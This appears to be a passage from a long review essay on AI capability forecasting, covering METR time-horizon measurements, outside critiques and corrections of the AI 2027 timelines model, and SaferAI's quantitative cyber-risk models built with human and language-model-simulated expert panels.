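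A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random task was the right target, but had built a different model that gave recent AI systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the outside analyst had treated rough estimates of task length as measured times, which would make tasks of equal length look more varied than they are. By the statistician's count, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. Experienced analysts working from METR's data can therefore reach 80% horizons that differ by a factor of ten or more. More accurate measurements of how long people take would probably do more to resolve the disagreement than a better curve.

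Refitting cannot resolve every objection. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the sample of human testers too small and biased, to support claims about AI replacing workers. METR concedes part of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse on messier ones. Its testers average about five years of relevant experience, and the time-horizon author writing for METR expects top engineers to be faster. When METR applied the method to computer tasks that rely on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

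### Longer tasks and real research work

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of arguments that people had rated for quality.

METR updated the chart on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix on diagnostics for the time horizon. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer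 tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than METR's own. If they are right, the best models are now well past the old limit of 16 hours.

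AI models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for its researchers, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A reader would need METR's rating scale to reconcile the two statements. Human ratings avoid the problem of a fitted curve but depend on the raters' judgment.

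METR's time horizons can also be checked against results that AI companies have begun to publish from their own research work. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

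OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of long tasks. If we place each group at the geometric midpoint of its range, METR's formula turns those rates into rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
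| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon barely changed, although success on the longer tasks more than doubled. This is because the curve became flatter, which puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour tasks in the table. Still, they suggest caution about Naam's conclusion, based on the 80% horizon, that progress has been much slower than forecast.

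The size of Naam's gap is harder to explain away. The long horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, because METR had not yet measured the newest models. The human times are also not directly comparable, because METR's testers were new to each task and an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. Allowing for that difference still leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. Most of the alternative curves in METR's March note would lengthen the 80% horizons and widen the gap.

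The kind of work explains the results better. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company could therefore report a longer or shorter horizon for the same AI model depending on which tasks its researchers had given it that month.

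## The AI 2027 timelines model, tested by outside readers of its code

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extended METR's time horizons into the future to estimate when AI would take over programming inside an AI company. The forecast supported *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may then kill everyone, depending on government policy. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

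The group also published its code and advertised a bounty for criticism. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group paid $500 each to two readers, Peter Johnson and a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The corrections they prompted moved one of the model's median dates by more than two years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and his collaborator Eli Lifland had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. According to a footnote on the front page, quoted in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027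 timeline forecasts*, the scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely date. The mode can come well before the median if a forecaster thinks long delays are possible.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines by what a company could do with 5% of its computing budget. With that share, a company with 100 research engineers would have to be able to run 3,000 AI agents, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

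The first method extends METR's trend:

1. Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.
3. Assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
4. Add about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they have released.
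5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats this many times, drawing new values for most of the numbers in each run. In 45% of Lifland's runs and 40% of Jurkovic's, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which makes growth "superexponential". In another 10%, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and in the rest the doubling time stays constant.

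The second method, which Lifland preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had tested both people and AI models. The forecasters guessed when AI would match the best human on it, and then how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would separate that system from a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, supplied its own numbers for the same structure:

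| Remaining gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people weeks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
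| Median date from this method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

Work without feedback accounts for 12 of the 32 months between Lifland's total and FutureSearch's. Lifland thought an AI system able to complete very long projects would already have mostly learned to work without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* also warns that people who forecast inside a framework find it hard to consider every factor, and this warning applies to every column.

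### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

Under the first method, Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027, although Lifland required a time horizon 80 times as long. The superexponential curve largely explains this. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. The first n of them take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an endless series of doublings fits into 45 months. A simulation that starts in April 2025 therefore has an infinite time horizon by January 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it cannot move that date. It only changes how many doublings are needed to reach a given target, such as Lifland's ten years (20,000 working hours):

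| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 |

An AI system that starts 60 billion times further from the target reaches it only eight months later. These figures leave out the adjustments for cost, secrecy and faster research, but the Reddit user mambo-12345 ran a similar test on the full simulation. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The median moved more than the most likely date because over half the runs did not use the superexponential curve.

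### Johnson's objections and the May 2025 update

Johnson raised the same problem with Lifland. Most of the early half of the forecast comes from runs on the superexponential curve, so the headline date depended largely on an assumption that readers could find only in a table and an expandable note. Lifland at first replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 were very different. He changed his mind after another reader asked whether it made sense to forecast a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if current AI could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks.

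Johnson also objected that nothing in the model limited AI-driven research when chips or other resources ran short, and that AI 2027 seemed to count one piece of evidence twice. AI 2027 cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but it separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could have caused the acceleration by itself.

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change, though Johnson did not necessarily endorse them. He also published what each one did to the median:

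| Change | Time-horizon method | RE-Bench method |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier as horizons lengthen | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
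| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% reduction per doubling | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Diminishing returns, which concern the model's structure, had the largest effect. The separate effects don't add up exactly because each comes from its own batch of 5,000 simulations.

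### What titotal found in the text and the code

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, objected to much more. Two influential numbers had no uncertainty in the original version, the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% reduction. The second sets the date of the infinite horizon, which is 90 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time and only 30 months away if each takes 15% less. According to Lifland's table, adding uncertainty about the 10% moved the median by only a month, but this does not show that the number is unimportant. A spread centred near 10% can leave the median almost unchanged even when a different central value would move it by years.

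The text and the code also differed. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026. But the code drew the date from ranges each forecaster had chosen, without using the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first claimed that the write-up had left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. He still thought most readers would assume that the fitted curve was used in the simulation.

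The curve depended on a guess that RE-Bench scores would level off at around 2.0, above the target of 1.5. AI 2027 reported that changing this ceiling made little difference, but it had tried only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target. With a ceiling below the target, such as 1.4, AI would never reach it.

#### Running the model backwards

A model of steady progress should be plausible for the past as well as the future, so titotal ran the equations backward. With research speed-ups included, the superexponential curve fit METR's historical measurements poorly. The curve labeled exponential fit better, though the speed-ups made it superexponential too. The formula also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

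titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A further comparison used six curves, each defensible if its supporters could explain away the measurements it missed:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's six weeks | Reaches Lifland's ten years |
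|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's medians | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster 2024–2025 trend continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

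titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. In their mid-2026 forecasts, the authors still expected AI to automate coding fully at some later date, which counts against the first row.

#### The graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website showed METR's measurements beside a rising curve, with a note that each doubling got 15% easier. The simulation used 10%, and titotal established that no version of it had produced the curve, which was a sketch. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, had meanwhile shared versions of the graph and pointed out that newly released AI models fell on the curve. That match was not a successful test of the timelines model, because the curve did not come from the model.

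### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The AI Futures Project answered in detail in late 2025, after an earlier reply in a comment:

| titotal's criticism | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| The research speed-up formula contradicts the past | Conceded. A bug caused most of the problem |
| The case for the superexponential curve is weak | Conceded that they had argued it poorly, but kept the curve |
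| The public graph did not come from the model | Conceded, with an apology for a further bug in it |
| The RE-Bench step serves no purpose | Mostly agreed. The successor model drops it |
| The write-up misrepresents the code | Denied, though they clarified several passages |
| Nobody should guess the RE-Bench ceiling | Rejected. Judgment has to fill in where data run out |
| The starting horizon should be uncertain | Plausible, but unlikely to change the result much |
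| The model has too many parameters for so little data | Simpler is better, but they would have to adjust for omitted factors by intuition |
| The ranges are still too narrow | True to some extent. Their own views allowed for more uncertainty |

The bug concerned how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland's medians were a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 at the end. The code took the geometric mean for the halfway point:

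√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the gain above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Simulated research was therefore running more than 60% too fast at the halfway point. When run backwards, the published formula drops below 1, as if early AI tools had slowed researchers down, whereas the intended formula never does. titotal had noticed the symptom and blamed an unjustified equation, and Lifland recognised it as a coding mistake. Fixing it moved the median forecast nine months later. The fix also brought the superexponential curve much closer to METR's past data, which the authors attributed largely to luck because they had never tested the fit before publishing.

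The May revisions and the bug fix moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Of the 27 months, 18 came from the May revisions that Johnson had prompted and nine from fixing the bug that titotal's test exposed. The authors considered a correction of this size normal in a young field, and stressed that 30% was still substantial.

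The AI 2027 forecasters also conceded a smaller point and withdrew an argument from their original write-up. They had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported superexponential growth. But shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was. If an early model waited seven months for release and a later one waited one month, the company finished them six months further apart than the release dates suggest.

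#### Why they now favour superexponential growth more

The authors later said that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% of the weight. Their main argument relies on METR's definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Growth at a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, the doublings must eventually speed up.

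titotal doubted that an infinite horizon meant anything, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. Lifland answered with a thought experiment about a human coder running at 100 times normal speed. In the time one person gets for a task, the fast coder can make 100 attempts. If each has an independent 2% chance of working, and the coder can recognise success, the chance that at least one works is 87%. This could hold however long the task is, as long as the chance per attempt doesn't fall much further.

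The second argument is that the skills needed change as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and catching mistakes. Those skills help with every part of a long project, so AI 2027 predicts that later doublings will come more easily.

Neither argument establishes when the acceleration starts. Lifland expected it to become substantial for tasks between weeks and months long. He also estimated how much easier later doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates implied that each doubling would take 7% less effort than the last for tasks between hours and weeks long, but 30% less for tasks between weeks and years long. By those estimates, a constant 10% reduction gives too much acceleration at first and too little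 later. The successor model keeps a constant rate, with a median of 8%, because its developers found no better curve that was equally simple.

They replied to the 15-nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On the same curve, a system 36 doublings further back would need about 16 years for its next doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This removes the absurd result, but it also means the original code let users change the starting horizon alone when the authors' reasoning required them to change the first doubling time too.

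#### A flawed model or no model

titotal declined to offer an alternative, on the grounds that precise forecasts would encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that such advice is hard to follow without numbers. Someone choosing whether to start law school has to act as if AI will transform the profession either soon or much later, even if they refuse to estimate when. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, or it could mean taking seriously the AI researchers who expect it within a few.

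The authors argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They compared the scenario to war games about Taiwan, which armies find useful without expecting any of them to come true. In the earlier discussion with Johnson, another commenter suggested, as a middle course, that a forecaster who can't say why a median should be 40 instead of 50 should report the whole range, because experience has had little chance to correct intuitions about unprecedented events.

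The review supports the authors' decision to publish the model, because nobody could have found the nine-month bug if the forecast had been only a date and a paragraph of reasons. It gives less support to how they presented it. The authors replied that the story went viral and the timelines model did not, but that also means many readers saw the dates without the model's caveats. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

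### The successor model and its 2026 updates

The group released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. It simulates progress from 2012 onwards, so users can see how well each run matches the past, and they can change the parameters on a website. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The new model initially put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one.

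The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its stated reasons included METR's new task suite, results for newer AI models and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change of judgment alone could move his forecast up to six months earlier.

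The authors had become uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore added two other starting points, the leading AI company's revenue and how much faster AI makes its engineers at coding. The authors gave the coding speed-up the most weight. In the simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

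log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the present speed-up. The same calculation gives about 44 months when it starts from that value.

The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. It comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project accepted that employees probably exaggerate, but argued that a constant exaggeration would not distort the growth rate. A footnote shows that the first figure was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different statistics. The AI Futures Project did use a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

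All three starting points gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and used the same model. The authors disclosed that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple version's output before setting his estimates for the coding speed-up.

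They also disclosed their adjustments to the model's output. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when his preferred method gave December 2028 and his personal median was 2030. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

### Grading the scenario against events

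The group also checks the scenario's predictions as their dates arrive. For quantities it can measure, it compares the actual pace of change with the scenario's. In early 2026 it put the actual pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and in the later update at 70–90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 32 months. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the group had meanwhile removed some predictions whose dates had passed, including benchmark scores for mid-2025.

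The authors thought the scenario described coding automation in early 2026 very accurately. It estimated that Chinese developers would be six months behind, close to the seven months the authors now measure. But it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort, which does not seem to have happened, and the authors doubted that leading American companies had reached the level of security it described. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI, although the authors suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

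Grades like these can show that the story's pace is too fast or too slow. Kokotajlo also uses them to forecast the Automated Coder, which would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's speed and in early 2028 at 60%. This assumes that the rest of the story will run at the same fraction of its planned speed as the part already graded. But titotal's two fitted curves were close together over the past and then differed by an infinite amount, so a good grade so far is weak evidence of which curve progress will follow. A good grade also doesn't test the April 2025 simulation, which never generated the story's month-by-month path.

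Even a simple comparison can depend on the start date. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 80% time horizon rose from 15 to 26 minutes. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025 gives a doubling time of about seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. In their reply, the forecasters also counted from 1 April, when they published their forecast, and got about four months, in line with the faster recent trend. But they used 3.2 months for the interval from 1 April to GPT-5's release on 7 August. The correct figure is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months.

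Later grades of the forecasts will be harder to interpret. In mid-2026 the forecasters realised that they had never agreed whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, a critic will have to establish how much any slowdown delayed it before judging the forecast.

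## Fixing a model's structure before estimating, and SaferAI's cyber risk models

The AI Futures Project's forecasters had good reason to avoid looking at results while choosing parameters. An analyst who knows the total can keep adjusting the steps, the definitions or the pooling rule until the total looks right. Fixing these choices before estimating removes the temptation to do so.

The fictitious cyber model leaves plenty of room for adjustment. Suppose its analysts have collected all their data and still face three choices:

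- They can count criminals who switch to ransomware from other crimes as new attackers, which makes 1,200 attackers in total, or leave them out, which makes 1,000.
- Six interviewees gave attempts multipliers of 1, 1, 1.2, 1.3, 2 and 2.5. The mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.25.
- They can pool the two experts' success rates into 10.5% with the arithmetic mean, or about 4.8% with the geometric mean of odds.

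Every option is defensible, but the eight combinations give annual damage from $132 million to $416 million, compared with $100 million without AI. The analysts could therefore report that AI increases damage by 32% or by 316%. They could end up with the figure they expected without being dishonest. People check surprising results more carefully, so mistakes that push a total towards the expected answer are more likely to survive.

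### One dataset and 29 answers

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, measured how much such choices matter when everyone starts from the same data. They asked 29 teams, totaling 61 analysts, whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered about 2,000 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain.

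The teams reported odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference. Their answers ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of background facts, such as a player's position or league, and various statistical methods. Before finishing, they commented on one another's methods without seeing the results. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread.

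Risk modellers probably have even more freedom, since these teams had recorded red cards to count. But the study does not show that pre-specification would have narrowed the range. All 29 teams could have published their plans in advance and still produced the same 29 answers. A plan stops a team from trying several analyses and publishing its favourite. To learn how much the choice of analysis matters, readers need a disclosed sensitivity analysis or a second team's analysis, as in the European reliability benchmarks.

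### What to fix before the first estimate

A pre-specified risk model would set out:

- the scenarios it covers, and the reason for leaving others out
- the steps, and whether an attacker needs all of them or only one
- the exact wording of each question, including units and dates
- the baseline values and their sources
- how the team will choose its experts
- what it will do with blank, extreme or inconsistent answers
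- the pooling rule, and whether the headline will be a mean or a median
- the sensitivity tests it will report, whatever they show

The team would then deposit the plan in a public archive that records the date. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials before they enrol the first patient.

Teams should be free to depart from a plan to correct a mistake. The AI 2027 forecasters were right to fix the bug that had moved their median by nine months, and would have been right even if they had written the faulty formula into a plan. But readers need a log of the changes. An entry for the cyber model might record that on 3 March the team capped the number of vulnerable firms at 200, because an expert had pointed out that victims run out. It would also record that the team had by then seen the answers about attempts but not those about success rates. The team would later add that the cap had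 cut the total from $317 million to at most $220 million. The note about what the team had seen matters most, because a change made before the team can work out the total deserves more trust than one made afterwards.

### How SaferAI built its nine models

SaferAI published nine cyber risk models in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team began by combining types of attacker, target and method. It ranked attackers on an existing scale of "operational capacity" from OC1 to OC5:

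| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Redirecting a firm's invoice payments after a phishing email |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's online services; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
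| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotaging a regional electricity network; sabotaging a much larger one |
| OC5: the top cyber unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from a weapons contractor |

The team kept scenarios that were common, realistic and different from one another, and in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. One of the main results is that AI available in late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. This proportion is not an estimate of how often AI helps attackers in general, because the team had already removed the cases where it expected little help.

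The team then set the structure of each model, which multiplies the same four factors as the fictitious one. They divided the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. They included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and assumed that every included step has to succeed. The model of ransomware against small firms has six steps: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, encrypting the files and getting paid. Because the chances multiply, if AI raised each one from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all six steps would double, from 26% to 53%.

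The team then set baseline values for a world without useful AI, using data from police, security companies and the press. One expert reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the changes the expert suggested. The team acknowledged that a reviewer who is given a finished baseline may stay too close to it.

The team looked at 24 benchmarks and chose two to link AI abilities to the four factors. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Neither tests social engineering, which the phishing scenarios depend on. Human or simulated experts estimated each factor, assuming that attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a stated difficulty.

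Finally, the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run used a single expert's answers, so a pessimist's answers stayed together, whereas Froolow mixed different experts' answers at random.

#### Built first, but not registered

The human experts answered questions about an existing structure, so SaferAI did not fit the steps to their answers. But its account of the method mentions no public registration, and readers have no dated plan to compare with the finished models. Murray and colleagues say they developed the general method by building cyber models, so it cannot serve as that plan.

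The team made some choices after trying alternatives. For example, it asked the simulated experts one round of questions instead of two, because early experiments suggested that a second round made little difference to the quality of the estimates. This choice is reasonable, but readers cannot tell how many other options the team tried and dropped.

No other team appears to have publicly registered an AI risk model before collecting its estimates. Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for a fixed set of premises, but he had already published his own overall probability.

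#### Turning five solved tasks into one number

SaferAI's use of BountyBench shows how much can depend on a minor rule. To estimate the risk from current AI, SaferAI had to decide which task marked the limit of the best system's ability. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, had solved five tasks, which came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks by difficulty.

The team added these ranks, which gives 113. It then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to less than that:

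1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

It therefore treated the AI system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Counting the solved tasks would have put the limit at 5, and using the hardest solved task would have put it at 41. For Cybench, the team used the share of tasks solved, which is closer to a count.

The human experts had given estimates for only five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 16th, 31st, 42nd and 47th in the team's table. With a limit of 14, the rule should select the task ranked 3rd. The team instead used the task ranked 16th, which the text lists as 13th. If the table is right, the human estimates for "current" AI describe a more capable system than they should under the rule. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because SaferAI published both the rule and the ranking.

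### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In the classic version, the experts see one another's answers and reasons only in an anonymous summary. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts also talk to one another.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only the scenario of ransomware against small firms, and the work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The scenario has ten factors, and the experts considered each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 questions to answer per round. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters.

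The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. The scale may explain part of this, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit.

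The experts also disagreed about what holds attackers back. Some thought the main barrier to joining a ransomware group was not technical, and mentioned that LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code. Many found it hard to judge from a hacking benchmark whether an AI system would negotiate well in the last step, getting paid. Some of the spread in their estimates for this step reflects a poorly chosen indicator, and more certainty about AI would not remove it.

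SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third as high, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

SaferAI doesn't compare the two rounds in its discussion of the human results. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the answers and report that the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55. They don't define the measure where they report it, so the drop of about a quarter shows only that the experts' answers moved closer together. It doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

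### Language models as simulated experts

The human study was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI tested this approach on the scenario the humans had already estimated.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when a model multiplies its factors. If the simulated experts give half the human estimate for each of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the total falls to an eighth. In some cases in SaferAI's comparison, the human answers implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' answers did.

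The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did, and they sometimes expected a more capable AI system to help attackers less than a weaker one would. Only the human experts' ranges became clearly more lopsided towards extreme losses as AI improved.

#### When a narrower range lowers the risk

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, current AI seemed to make the expected harm smaller. The simulated experts gave a reason, that unreliable AI tools can mislead skilled attackers. But SaferAI identified a second cause in the ranges. For quantities, it used a distribution whose mean is:

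(lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) / 6

To take made-up numbers, suppose the best guess for damage without AI is $100,000, with limits of $50,000 and $500,000. The mean is about $158,000. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to $110,000 for AI-assisted attacks but narrows the limits to $80,000 and $150,000. The mean falls by 29%, to about $112,000, even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks 10% more damaging.

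A plan could have anticipated a result like this, for example with a rule that the team questions any range narrower than the baseline's. SaferAI did have a human expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values, but a range of $80,000 to $150,000 looks plausible on its own.

#### Is this independent re-estimation?

SaferAI's five "experts" were personas on one language model, so they were closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel. SaferAI also wrote the prompts and supplied the structure and the baseline values. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study and found that changing the persona affected the answers less than changing the language model. Different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after reading a summary of the panel's answers. The same persona on two different language models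 differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it.

Their repeat, with panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, comes closer to independent re-estimation. It still used SaferAI's structure and baselines, and Fritz is an author of both papers. The panels again tracked the humans well on probabilities. For the two counts in the model, these are the final medians for the most capable AI:

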